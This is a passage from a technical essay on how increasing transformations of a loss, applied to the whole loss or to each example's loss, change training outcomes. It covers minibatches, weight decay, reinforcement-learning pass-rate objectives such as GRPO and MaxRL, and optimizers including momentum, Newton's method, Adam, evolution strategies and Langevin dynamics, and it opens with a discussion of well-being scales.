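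Part of her reasoning is that rankings of lotteries reflect how much a change matters to someone, while a scale based on physical differences between states of happiness may not. There might be many more distinguishable states between two high levels of happiness than between two low levels, even if people ordinarily judged the two gains equally large. But everyday judgements about well-being go beyond a ranking of lives. Greaves agrees, for example, that a hundred dollars usually makes a greater difference to someone struggling to afford food than to someone comfortably off.

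Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a method that could make such judgements more precise without lotteries. A person directly ranks exchanges of one outcome for another. An outcome counts as halfway between a neutral one and a good one if moving from the neutral outcome to it is as good as moving from it to the good one. Repeating the procedure finds quarters, eighths and so on. If people can make these comparisons consistently, their concept of well-being may already determine a scale, and Sen's question of whether that scale agrees with their attitudes to risk has a substantive answer. Greaves's claim of indeterminacy therefore depends on such judgements being too imprecise to determine a single scale.

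## Transforming the parts of a summed loss

Unlike transforming the whole loss, applying an increasing function f to each example's loss before averaging can change the ranking of models, the paths of gradient flow and the location of the minimum.

### Squared errors and their roots

Suppose that a model consists of one number, c, and the data are 0, 0 and 10. The mean squared error is

[c² + c² + (c − 10)²]/3

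It is lowest at the mean of the data, c = 10/3, where it equals 22.2. Its square root is lowest at the same place, where it equals 4.7. But taking the root of each squared error before averaging gives

[|c| + |c| + |c − 10|]/3

which is lowest at the median of the data, c = 0.

The chain rule explains the difference. If L is the average of the losses ℓᵢ, then

∇f(L) = f′(L) · average of ∇ℓᵢ

∇(average of f(ℓᵢ)) = average of f′(ℓᵢ)·∇ℓᵢ

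Applying f to the average loss scales every example's gradient by the same factor, but applying f to each loss scales each gradient by its own factor, which shifts the balance between examples. A squared error pulls c towards its data point in proportion to the distance. At c = 10/3, the data point 10 is twice as far away as the two zeros, so it balances them. If f is the square root, its derivative is smaller for larger errors and exactly cancels the effect of distance. All three points then pull equally hard, so the two zeros outweigh the 10 and the best c is 0. Squaring each squared error has the opposite effect and moves the best c up to 4.42.

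Transforming the parts can also change the path without moving the minimum. The quadratic (x² + 4y²)/2 is the sum of x²/2 and 2y², and the sum of their square roots is (|x| + 2|y|)/√2. From (1, 1), gradient flow on this new loss moves in a straight line to (0.5, 0) and then along the x-axis to (0, 0), instead of following the curve y = x⁴. The minimum is the same because (0, 0) minimizes both parts. In the example with three data points, no single c fits them all, so the c that minimizes the sum depends on f.

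Positive affine functions are safe inside the average, as they are in expected-utility theory.

### Minibatches

Since large training runs estimate each gradient from a sample of the data, called a minibatch, a program that takes the square root of each batch's mean squared error is transforming parts of the loss, even if its formula appears to transform the whole. For the data 0, 0 and 10, averaging over all possible batches gives these best values of c:

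| Examples per batch | Mean squared error | Root of each batch's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

With one example per batch, the program minimizes the average absolute error and finds the median. Only the full batch gives the mean.

If L_B is the loss on a random batch, the expected gradient of f(L_B) is

E[f′(L_B)]·∇L + Cov(f′(L_B), ∇L_B)

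The factor in front of ∇L affects only speed, but the covariance is a bias that can change the direction of the average update. It arises because batches with unusually high losses also tend to have unusual gradients. The bias is zero if f is affine, and it shrinks as batches grow and their losses vary less. Calculating f′ from a running average of earlier batch losses avoids most of it, because the factor then hardly depends on which examples are in the current batch.

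The same problem arises when people report results. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so both rank models in the same order. Suppose one model has cross-entropies of 2 and 4 on two batches of equal size, while another has 3.1 on both. The first model has the lower average cross-entropy, and its overall perplexity is 20.1 against 22.2. But averaging the two batches' perplexities gives 31.0 against 22.2, which reverses the ranking.

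### Penalties and constants

Weight decay, in its simplest form, adds a penalty λR to the loss, where R is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the penalty's strength. Transforming the data loss L but not the penalty changes the balance between them. At a minimum of f(L) + λR,

∇L + [λ/f′(L)]·∇R = 0

The transformed problem therefore has the critical points of the original one with a penalty strength of λ/f′(L). Even multiplication by a constant has an effect. With a penalty of c² in the three-point example, the results are:

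| Loss to minimize | Best c |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error + c² | 1.67 |
| 10 × mean squared error + c² | 3.03 |
| Root mean squared error + c² | 0.27 |

Multiplying λ by 10 as well would undo the effect in the second row. For the square root, f′(L) is about 0.089 at the minimum, so the penalty is effectively about 11 times as strong. Its effective strength, λ/f′(L), also changes during training. If f is the logarithm, this equals λL, so the penalty weakens as the loss falls towards zero.

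Adding a constant bᵢ to each example's loss doesn't change which parameters minimize the total loss, as long as no bᵢ depends on the parameters. The constants can differ between examples because their sum is still a constant. They must be added after any transformation of the individual losses, though. For example, adding 100 to each squared error before taking square roots moves the best c from 0 to 2.99.

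### The objective behind a pass rate

Transformations inside an average are common when developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming. The model samples several answers to a prompt, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. An update then makes the correct answers more likely. The pass rate p is the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly.

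Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several such algorithms follow noisy estimates of the gradient of

J = average over prompts of h(p)

where h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. The loss is again −J.

The derivation starts with one prompt. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y, and let R be its reward. The pass rate is the sum of π(y) over the correct answers. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y),

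∇p = E[R·∇log π(y)]

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, averages R·∇log π(y) over the sampled answers. Its expected update is ∇p, so h(p) = p.

Rejection sampling discards the incorrect answers and averages ∇log π(y) over the rest. The expected value of ∇log π(y), given that the answer is correct, is

E[R·∇log π(y)]/p = ∇p/p = ∇log p

so h is the logarithm. This is exact if the program keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers. If it samples M answers and skips the prompt when all are wrong, the expected update is smaller by a factor of 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ, the probability of at least one correct answer. The corresponding h approaches the logarithm, up to a constant, as M grows.

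GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a large group, the average is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting p does not change the expected update, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 and the expected value of ∇log π(y) is therefore zero. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin√p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the same result and notes that it is approximate for small groups. Small groups give noisy estimates of p, and programs usually skip a group if all its rewards are equal.

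Davis and Recht also start from a smooth h and choose a weight for each answer, based on its own reward and the number of other correct answers in the group, so that the expected update approximates the gradient of h(p). If h is a polynomial of degree M or less, M answers are enough to match the gradient exactly.

### How the choice of h weights the prompts

With a single prompt, J is just h(p), and every h gives the same gradient-flow path. With several prompts, the gradient of J is the average of h′(p)·∇p, so h determines how much each prompt counts:

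| Algorithm | h(p) | Weight, h′(p) | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin√p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.05 | 2 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 |

A prompt with a pass rate of 1 percent gets 5 times the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 50 percent under GRPO, and 50 times the weight under the logarithm. GRPO's weight also rises again for easy prompts. At p = 0.99 it is 10.05, the same as at p = 0.01, while the logarithm's is 1.01.

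The figures above assume unlimited sampling. With 16 answers per prompt, the formulas of Davis and Recht give GRPO weights of about 3.7 at a pass rate of p = 0.01 and 1.9 at p = 0.5. Averaging over the correct answers gives weights of 14.9 and 2.0. At p = 0.01, a group of 16 contains a correct answer only about 15 percent of the time, which limits the effect of any weighting.

The weights also overstate how much training concentrates on hard prompts, because ∇p itself is small when p is near 0 or 1. Suppose that a single parameter z controls a prompt's pass rate through p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Then dp/dz = p(1 − p), and the total push on z is h′(p)·p(1 − p):

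| h(p) | Push on z | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| 2·arcsin√p | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.0995 | 0.5 |
| log p | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.5 |

With the logarithm, the push on the hard prompt is twice the push on the medium one. With GRPO it is about a fifth of the push on the medium one, and with REINFORCE about a twenty-fifth. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the same three expressions for language models when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward.

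### When prompts compete

If a model is expressive enough to answer every prompt correctly every time, doing so maximizes J for every increasing h. Davis and Recht conclude that in this case the choice of h can affect only the course of training. They compare this choice to the one between logistic loss and hinge loss, two standard classification losses that give comparable classifiers when there is enough data.

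A model with less capacity has to trade the pass rate on some prompts against the pass rate on others. Suppose that two-thirds of the prompts are of type A, with correct answer a, and the rest are of type B, with correct answer b. A model too limited to tell the types apart answers a with some probability w and b otherwise. The average pass rate, (1 + w)/3, and GRPO's objective are both highest at w = 1. The average log pass rate goes to minus infinity as the pass rate on either type approaches zero, so its maximum is in between, at w = 2/3.

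Which outcome is better depends on how people will use the model. Let pass@k be the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over prompts:

| Objective | Best w | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of p, or of 2·arcsin√p | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Average of log p | 2/3 | 56% | 99% |

Someone who can check answers and try again would want the second model, and someone who needs a single answer would want the first.

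### Arguments for the logarithm

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) argues that the logarithm is the right choice for tasks with correct and incorrect answers. Ordinary classifiers learn by maximizing the log-probability of the correct label, which is the same as minimizing cross-entropy. A language model that reasons before answering also has some probability of reaching the correct answer, but the sampling of its reasoning isn't differentiable, so in the paper's view developers maximize expected reward only as a workaround.

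They support the argument with the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k answers are all wrong. For a single prompt, the gradient is therefore

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

Expected reward keeps only the pass@1 term. Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL, averages ∇log π(y) over the correct answers in a group of N, which they prove gives exactly the first N terms in expectation. Sampling more answers therefore moves the objective closer to log p, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise. The basic estimator is the same as rejection sampling with M answers, and the two papers' formulas for h differ only by a constant. The experiments use a version that also subtracts an average to reduce noise and skips prompts with no correct answer, which removes the last of the N terms.

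The series describes MaxRL well but is weak support for choosing the logarithm. Near p = 1, any smooth h with a positive slope is approximately linear in p, so expected reward is as much a first-order approximation to √p as to log p. The analogy with classification is a better argument, but Davis and Recht had already questioned it. They point out that maximizing log p is ordinary maximum likelihood only if a prompt has one correct answer. If a prompt has several, the problem resembles classification where any of several labels is acceptable. Tajwar and colleagues count equivalent final answers as one and treat the reasoning as an unobserved step. This fits many mathematics problems but fits less well where answers differ in substance, such as different routes through a maze.

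Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the identity. They expect the best choice to vary by task and say the practical effects are hard to guess when there are many prompts. They report no experiments, so the comparisons by Tajwar and colleagues are useful evidence.

### Experiments with different pass-rate objectives

Image classification allows a direct comparison with exact maximum likelihood, which here is cross-entropy training. Tajwar and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet. The reinforcement-learning versions sampled labels and received a reward of 1 for the correct one. The pass rate started at about 0.1 percent, and with REINFORCE it was still below 0.3 percent after 1,500 steps. MaxRL approached the results of cross-entropy training when it sampled at least 1,024 labels per image. GRPO improved with more samples but remained worse than both.

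The logistic example predicts this pattern, since at p = 0.001 the push is about 0.001 under REINFORCE, 0.03 under GRPO and 1 under the logarithm. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports a similar test with the same network and dataset, in which REINFORCE again stalled and GRPO again fell short of exact maximum likelihood. However, starting from random parameters puts REINFORCE at an unusual disadvantage, since language models normally begin reinforcement learning with some ability at the task.

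In a second test, Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with about 3 million parameters briefly on worked examples and then on a million different mazes. After 9,000 steps, MaxRL with 4 answers per maze beat RLOO with 128. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward, so its h is still the identity. In a third test, they trained a language model with 360 million parameters for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

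The table gives results, in percent, for GSM8K and for a longer maze run with smaller batches. It includes PKPO, which maximizes pass@16 directly and so corresponds to h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Test | GRPO | PKPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, pass@1 | 39.6 | 74.5 | 84.4 |
| Mazes, pass@16 | 41.3 | 76.7 | 92.2 |
| Mazes, pass@256 | 43.0 | 77.9 | 94.3 |
| GSM8K, pass@1 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K, pass@16 | 40.1 | 53.6 | 60.3 |
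| GSM8K, pass@1024 | 48.8 | 75.9 | 83.4 |

MaxRL's large advantage at high k fits the two-type example. Its advantage at pass@1 is more surprising, since GRPO's objective is closer to the average pass rate. MaxRL also beats PKPO at pass@16, which PKPO is designed to maximize. GRPO and PKPO evidently did not reach the best values of their own objectives, probably partly because of how they weight prompts during training. PKPO's weight is 16(1 − p)¹⁵, which is 13.8 at p = 0.01 but 0.0005 at p = 0.5, so a prompt has almost no effect on training once the model can solve it half the time.

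A difference in speed is unlikely to explain the GSM8K results. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes over the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. By then GRPO and RLOO had lost much of their pass@k, while MaxRL had kept far more. If the runs had followed the same path at different speeds, models with similar pass@1 should also have had similar pass@k.

The largest test used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems, 16 answers per problem and 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. It improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Given a perfect checker, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to solve the same number of problems. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the larger model solved 27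 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after MaxRL training. It solved 23 after GRPO training, the same number as the base model.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested h(p) = √p, which gives a weight of 1/(2√p). MaxRL did better than √p on ImageNet, mazes and GSM8K. On GSM8K, its pass@2048 was about 20 percentage points higher. With the 4-billion-parameter model, MaxRL matched or beat √p on all four benchmarks. The choice of h therefore matters in practice, although an expressive enough model would have the same optimum under each h. The evidence for the logarithm in particular is more limited, because the tests cover only a few alternatives and mostly small models.

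Changing h alters the overall size of the gradients as well as the relative weights of the prompts. Decugis and colleagues measured MaxRL's gradients at 2.82 times the size of those from a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean. Matching the two would have required cutting MaxRL's learning rate by the same factor. Tajwar and colleagues tried eight learning rates on ImageNet, but they list only one rate for all methods in their language-model settings. They did set the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, so a change in the balance between penalty and reward cannot account for the results.

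### Noise and the best choice of prompts

Decugis and colleagues provide evidence from larger models. They trained language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems and varied α in the weight

h′(p) = (1 − p)^(α−1)

With α = 1 this is expected reward, and with α = 2 it is proportional to the gradient of pass@2. Larger values put more emphasis on hard prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model did best with α = 2, which improved pass@k by about 5 percent over GRPO, but the larger model did better with α = 1. Across the settings tested, concentrating on prompts with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.5 gave the best pass@1 and pass@100.

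Their explanation is that hard prompts give more useful gradients, but noisier ones because correct answers are rare. Emphasizing a few prompts also reduces the effective batch size. They estimate that at an average pass rate of 0.5, α = 3 is worthwhile only if hard prompts carry at least 2.25 times as much signal as the average prompt. They propose lowering α as pass rates rise, because hard prompts become easier during training, and a run that does this has no single h.

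These results favour Davis and Recht's view that the best h depends on the task, and suggest that it also depends on the model and the stage of training. They do not directly contradict the MaxRL experiments, because the tasks, models and learning rules differ.

Decugis and colleagues also found effects that h does not seem to capture. They multiplied the weight of incorrect answers by 1/δ and left correct answers unchanged. In expectation, this changes h′(p) from 1 to 1 − p + p/δ. With δ = 0.5, the new weight is 1 + p, which ranges only from 1 to 2. Yet models trained with δ below 1 learned quickly at first and later lost diversity, and most of the change in the model's output layer was along a single direction. The mild reweighting of prompts is unlikely to be the whole cause. Sampling noise and the learning rule's limits on each update are more plausible causes, and the expected gradient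 includes neither.

### Rewards with more than two values

When a task has graded rewards, a transformation can act even further inside the average, on the reward of each answer. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a pilot in which a teacher model judged each answer and the reward depended on q, the probability the teacher assigned to a favourable verdict. Using log q as the reward improved accuracy by 21.0 percentage points on GSM8K and 5.7 on a programming test. Using q itself gave 17.7 and 0.3 points, and using only whether q exceeded one half gave 11.7 and 3.0. Each version had a single run and about 300 test questions per subject, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

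Graded rewards can also produce an expected update that is not the gradient of any objective. With binary rewards, each prompt has one pass rate p, and any expected update of the form w(p)·∇p is the gradient of h(p), where h is the integral of w. With three possible rewards, a prompt has two free probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and the expected update is w₁·∇p₁ + w₂·∇p₂. If the two probabilities can vary independently, this is the gradient of a function of them only if ∂w₁/∂p₂ = ∂w₂/∂p₁.

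*ODRPO* (2026) tests a version of this condition for the rewards 1, 2 and 3 and finds that both GRPO and MaxRL violate it. The violation shrinks as the groups of answers grow but does not disappear at the group sizes tested. When the condition is violated, the algorithm still specifies every update, but the updates are not the gradient of any function of the reward probabilities.

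## How the learning rule changes what counts as equivalent

An increasing transformation of the whole loss preserves gradient-flow paths because the flow moves continuously and depends only on the current gradient. Practical learning rules take finite steps, and many also average earlier gradients, rescale each parameter separately or involve noise. Each of these features changes which transformations of the loss preserve the training path.

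### Finite steps

One step of gradient descent on f(L) subtracts η·f′(L)·∇L from the parameters, so it equals a step on L with learning rate η·f′(L). The factor f′(L) changes only the speed of gradient flow, but in gradient descent it changes where the step ends and therefore where the next gradient is computed.

On the quadratic L = (x² + 4y²)/2 with η = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.6. Starting from (1, 1), the points therefore lie on the curve y = x^4.85, where the exponent is log 0.6/log 0.9. The flow follows y = x⁴. Multiplying the loss by a constant moves the points elsewhere:

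| Loss | Factor on x per step | Factor on y per step | Points from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × L | 0.99 | 0.96 | on y = x^4.06 |
| L | 0.9 | 0.6 | on y = x^4.85 |
| 2 × L | 0.8 | 0.2 | on y = x^7.21 |
| 4 × L | 0.6 | −0.6 | alternate between y = x and y = −x |
| 6 × L | 0.4 | −1.4 | y grows without limit |

With L², the factor f′(L) = 2L is 5 at the start, so the first step crosses the valley floor (the x-axis), going from (1, 1) to (0.5, −1). The second step crosses back to about (0.29, 0.70), whereas gradient flow on L² never crosses the x-axis.

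When a transformation makes gradient flow reach a minimum in finite time, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate can fail to settle there. For the one-parameter loss L = x²/2, √(2L) is |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step therefore has length 0.1, however close the minimum is. A run from 0.25 goes to 0.15 and 0.05, then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 forever. On log L, the same learning rate gives a step of length 0.2/|x|, which grows as x approaches zero. A run from 1 goes to 0.8, 0.55 and 0.19, then jumps to −0.89, and it never settles unless a step lands exactly on zero.

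Dividing the learning rate by f′(L) at every step undoes any of these transformations, so the loss determines the path only together with a learning-rate schedule. In Singh's results on recovering a 40-by-40 matrix, gradient descent had an average error of 0.113 at a learning rate of 0.003, 0.131 at 0.01 and 0.437 at 0.03, and it diverged at 0.1. If the runs stopped at the same value of the original loss, tripling the loss at a learning rate of 0.01 would have been equivalent to using a rate of 0.03, and would have more than tripled the error.

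A program can avoid this sensitivity by searching along the downhill line for the point with the lowest loss. That point is the same for L and f(L), because it depends only on the order of the losses. From (1, 1), the search ends at about (0.74, −0.05). Every increasing f with a positive derivative gives the same points, although the steps are long and the points don't follow the gradient-flow path.

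### Momentum

Momentum makes the parameters behave like a ball rolling through a thick fluid. In continuous time, the heavy-ball equation is

d²θ/dt² + γ·dθ/dt = −∇L

where γ is the friction. Multiplying the loss by a puts a factor a on the right-hand side. The new clock s = √a·t removes it, since each time derivative contributes a factor √a:

d²θ/ds² + (γ/√a)·dθ/ds = −∇L

A run on aL with friction γ therefore follows the same path as a run on L with friction γ/√a, if both start from rest. Lowering the friction generally changes the path. On the quadratic with γ = 5, a ball released at (1, 1) approaches the minimum without crossing either axis. Multiplying the loss by 4 is equivalent to lowering the friction to 2.5, which makes the ball cross the x-axis and reach about (0.48, −0.08) before turning back. A constant factor leaves the path unchanged only when the friction is zero.

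For a general f, the clock has to run at the rate c = √f′(L), which changes along the run. The same calculation gives

d²θ/ds² + [γ/c + d(log c)/ds]·dθ/ds = −∇L

The second term in the bracket acts as extra friction where c is rising and as a push where c is falling. It is present even if γ is zero, so a non-affine f generally changes the path with or without friction.

Singh nevertheless proves that gradient descent with momentum converges to gradient flow as the learning rate η goes to zero. In that limit, momentum on f(L) therefore follows the same path as plain gradient flow on L. The two conclusions concern different limits. In Singh's lemma, each update averages past gradients, weighting each one β times as much as the next, and β stays fixed as η shrinks. With β = 0.9, the weighted average age of these gradients is at most 9 steps, or 9η of flow time. This age goes to zero with η,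 so momentum has no effect in the limit.

The heavy-ball equation describes runs in which β approaches 1 as the steps shrink. Its discrete version with time step h has learning rate h² and β = 1 − γh. The memory lasts about 1/(γh) steps, which is 1/γ units of time however small h is.

The quadratic shows how small the steps must be for Singh's limit to apply. With β = 0.9, y still oscillates around zero at η = 0.01. At η = 0.001, the late part of the run follows y ∝ x^4.12, and at η = 0.0001 the exponent is 4.01. The lemma covers only a fixed amount of flow time, and its error bound is proportional to β/(1 − β), so it gives no guarantee about the end of a long run.

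### Newton's method

Newton's method uses second derivatives to jump to the point where the gradient would be zero if the loss were exactly quadratic. It subtracts from the parameters the vector d that solves Hd = g, where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. On the quadratic example, it reaches the minimum in one step from any starting point.

For f(L), the gradient is f′(L)·g, and the second-derivative matrix gains a term:

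f′(L)·H + f″(L)·ggᵀ

To see whether the new step is a multiple of the old one, substitute k·d and use Hd = g:

[f′(L)·H + f″(L)·ggᵀ]·k·d = k·[f′(L) + f″(L)·gᵀd]·g

This must equal f′(L)·g, which gives

k = 1/[1 + (f″(L)/f′(L))·gᵀd]

Replacing L with f(L) multiplies the Newton step by a scalar k. For positive affine f, f″ is zero and k = 1, so the step is unchanged. *Loss-Transformation Invariance in the Damped Newton Method* (Shestakov, Bohara and colleagues, 2025) proves that multiplying the step size on f(L) by 1/k makes the run identical to the one on L.

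Without that correction, the sign of k matters. If L = x²/2, then gᵀd = x² = 2L, and one full Newton step from x = 1 has these results:

| Transformed loss | k | New x |
|---|---|---|
| aL + b, with a > 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L² | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| exp(L) | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| √L | undefined | none |
| log L | −1 | 2 |

The function log(x²/2) has slope 2/x and second derivative −2/x², so each step of Newton's method replaces x with 2x, doubling the distance from the minimum. This happens because the method steps to an estimate of where the slope is zero, and on a curve that bends downward that estimate lies uphill. For √L the second derivative is zero, so the equation for the step has no solution.

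Transforming the loss can also make a diverging Newton run converge. Shestakov and colleagues start from x = 0.8 on the loss log(1 + x²). The first full Newton step goes to −2.84, and the run then diverges. The run converges on 2x·arctan x, an increasing function of the same loss.

The correction has been used to explain an earlier observation about finding a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. The loss was the sum of the violations, each raised to the power p, and the best fixed multipliers for the Newton step were about 0.95, 1.95, 2.95 and 3.95 for p = 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the sum of squared violations behaves like a quadratic and the loss is roughly that sum raised to the power p/2, the multiplier should be p − 1. The observed values are each about 0.05 below this prediction, although the explanation is approximate because the power is applied to each violation separately,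 not to the whole sum.

The Levenberg–Marquardt method, a common safeguard, adds λ times the identity matrix to H. Multiplying λ by f′(L) preserves the step's direction but changes its length unless f is affine. Shestakov and colleagues prove that, in general, no choice of λ for the transformed loss reproduces the original run.

### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) sets out the rule. After corrections for the averages' zero starting values, each parameter moves by

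−η·m/(√v + ε)

where m is the average gradient, v is the average squared gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Multiplying the loss by a > 0 multiplies both m and √v by a, so the step is unchanged if ε is zero. *Unit Scaling* (2023) uses a stronger form of this property, in which each parameter's gradient can be multiplied by its own positive factor, provided the factors stay constant throughout training. If ε is above zero, multiplying the loss by a has the same effect as dividing ε by a. At the common setting of ε = 10⁻⁸, ε is negligible for gradients around 10⁻⁴, but multiplying the loss by 10⁻⁴ would make √v equal to ε and halve the steps. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) finds a similar smooth departure from exact invariance for networks whose output does not depend on the length of their weight vectors.

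The cancellation applies only to a factor on the whole loss. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) trained with Adam on three data sources of different scales. When the loss grew with the scale of the data, the largest-scale source reached a low error within about 10 steps, the next within about 20 and the smallest within about 105. With a loss that removed the scale, all three took about 10 steps. Adam could not correct the imbalance because it received the sources' gradients already summed with unequal weights.

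A non-affine f multiplies the gradient by a factor that changes during the run, and Adam's averages combine gradients from different times. Suppose Adam receives the gradient (1, 3) and then (1, 1). If we ignore the averaging in m, v is about (1, 5), and the second step points along (1, 0.45). If f′(L) is 10 at the first gradient and 1 at the second, v becomes about (50.5, 450.5), and the second step points along (1, 0.33). The first gradient now dominates v, so the step changes in direction as well as length.

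How much this matters depends on how quickly f′(L) changes compared with Adam's memory, which at the usual settings is about 10 steps for m and 1,000 for v. If the loss changes slowly enough, f′(L) is nearly constant over the memory and almost cancels in the ratio m/√v. In the small-step limit with fixed memory settings, exact gradients and ε = 0, it cancels completely. The ratio then tends to the sign of the gradient, so each parameter with a nonzero gradient moves at the same constant speed. Transforming the loss by a function with a positive derivative changes neither the path nor its timing in this limit.

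The resulting path differs from that of gradient flow. On the quadratic, starting from (1, 1), Adam with ε = 0 moves along the straight line y = x for every such f, even with finite steps, because the y-gradient is always 4 times the x-gradient and the factor of 4 cancels.

### Gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Adam

Singh's experiments separate the effect of a common factor, as in scalar-Adam, from the effect of one factor per parameter, as in Adam. The matrix-recovery task gave these average errors over three starting points:

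| Learning rule | Lowest learning rate tested that fitted the data | Recovery error at that rate | Recovery error at a rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.003 | 0.113 | 0.131 |
| Scalar-Adam | 0.0003 | 0.165 | 0.357 |
| Adam | 0.0003 | 0.560 | 0.573 |

The first two errors fall as the steps shrink, as expected if both rules approach the same flow. To isolate the cause of Adam's larger error, Singh interpolated between Adam and scalar-Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. Gradually removing the per-parameter scaling lowered the error from 0.576 to 0.201, with momentum and the other settings unchanged.

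On the two main hyperspectral scenes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, gradient descent and scalar-Adam agreed to within 10⁻⁵ in error on unseen entries and to within 0.02 in effective rank, a measure of how many independent patterns a matrix contains. Gradient descent needed about 10,000 steps to reach this point and scalar-Adam about 60,000. Across all four scenes and two amounts of data, Adam's matrix was at least 293 times as far from gradient descent's as scalar-Adam's was.

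This is good evidence that a common factor mostly preserves the solution and that per-parameter factors do not. The evidence about transformed losses is indirect, because Singh changed the learning rule and never trained on f(L). Singh's theoretical results cover a scalar factor that depends on the current parameters, but not scalar-Adam's running average, so the agreement at the end of training is observed but not proved. Scalar-Adam's distance from gradient descent also remained up to 15 times the baseline distance on three of the four scenes.

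A different learning rule can lead to a better or worse solution. When Singh chose the best learning rate for each rule, gradient descent predicted unseen entries better in some cases and Adam did in others. Adam's largest advantage was 11 percent.

### Rules that use only ranks

Evolution strategies search without gradients. They sample points from a probability distribution, compare their losses, and shift the distribution towards the better points. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold et al., 2011) derives a family of such rules by requiring that increasing transformations of the loss not affect the search.

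A learning rule can adjust a distribution over points to lower the expected loss of a sampled point. Such a distribution is a lottery, so its expected loss is subject to the same restriction as expected utility. Ollivier and colleagues note that invariance under every increasing transformation means one can only compare losses, "not sum them up".

The learning rule replaces the loss at a point with its quantile, the share of the current distribution that has a lower loss. A fixed decreasing function turns quantiles into weights, for example 1 for the best half and 0 for the rest. The rule then moves the distribution along the natural gradient to increase the expected weight. The natural gradient measures distances between distributions independently of how they are parameterized.

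In practice, the program draws N points, ranks them and uses the ranks to estimate the quantiles. With a normal distribution of fixed width and mean μ, one update is

μ ← μ + δ·Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)

where δ is the step size and wᵢ depends only on the rank of xᵢ. Suppose that μ = 1, the loss is x²/2, and the samples are 0.2, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.9. The best two get weight 1/4 each. With δ = 1, the new mean is 1 + (−0.8 − 0.2)/4 = 0.75. The result is 0.75 for x⁴, log(x²/2) or any other increasing function of the loss, because the ranks are the same.

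This invariance includes the timing and holds for finite steps and finite samples. It also covers functions whose derivative is zero or does not exist, such as (L − 1)³, which stops gradient flow at L = 1. For particular families of distributions, the construction gives versions of established methods, including CMA-ES, which adapts the width of a normal distribution in every direction. Earlier work used rank-based weights in such methods as a heuristic for stability. Ollivier and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, the rank-based update converges to the exact update for the quantile objective.

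Ranks can differ between losses that have the same gradient-flow paths. The losses L and M from the two-minimum example have the same paths, although M puts the right minimum lower. An evolution strategy that samples both basins compares points across them, so it treats L and M differently. For this strategy, the losses equivalent to L are the functions f(L), with one increasing f for the whole space. An ordinal utility is likewise defined only up to an increasing transformation.

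### Injected noise

Adding random motion to gradient flow makes the sizes of loss differences matter. The standard model is Langevin dynamics:

dθ = −∇L·dt + √(2T)·dW

Here dW is a small random displacement, equally strong in every direction, and the temperature T sets its strength. If the loss rises fast enough far from its minima, the long-run probability density of finding the parameters at θ is proportional to

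exp(−L(θ)/T)

Adding a constant to L multiplies exp(−L/T) by the same factor everywhere, and normalization removes that factor. Multiplying L by a changes the distribution unless T is also multiplied by a. Applying a non-affine f to L makes the density proportional to exp(−f(L)/T), and in general no choice of T recovers the original distribution.

The long-run density at a lower-loss point is exp(ΔL/T) times the density at a higher-loss point, where ΔL is the difference in their losses. With T = 0.05, a loss difference of 0.1 makes the density at the lower-loss point about 7.4 times as high. An observer who knows the long-run distribution but not the temperature can determine the loss only up to a positive affine transformation, as with a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

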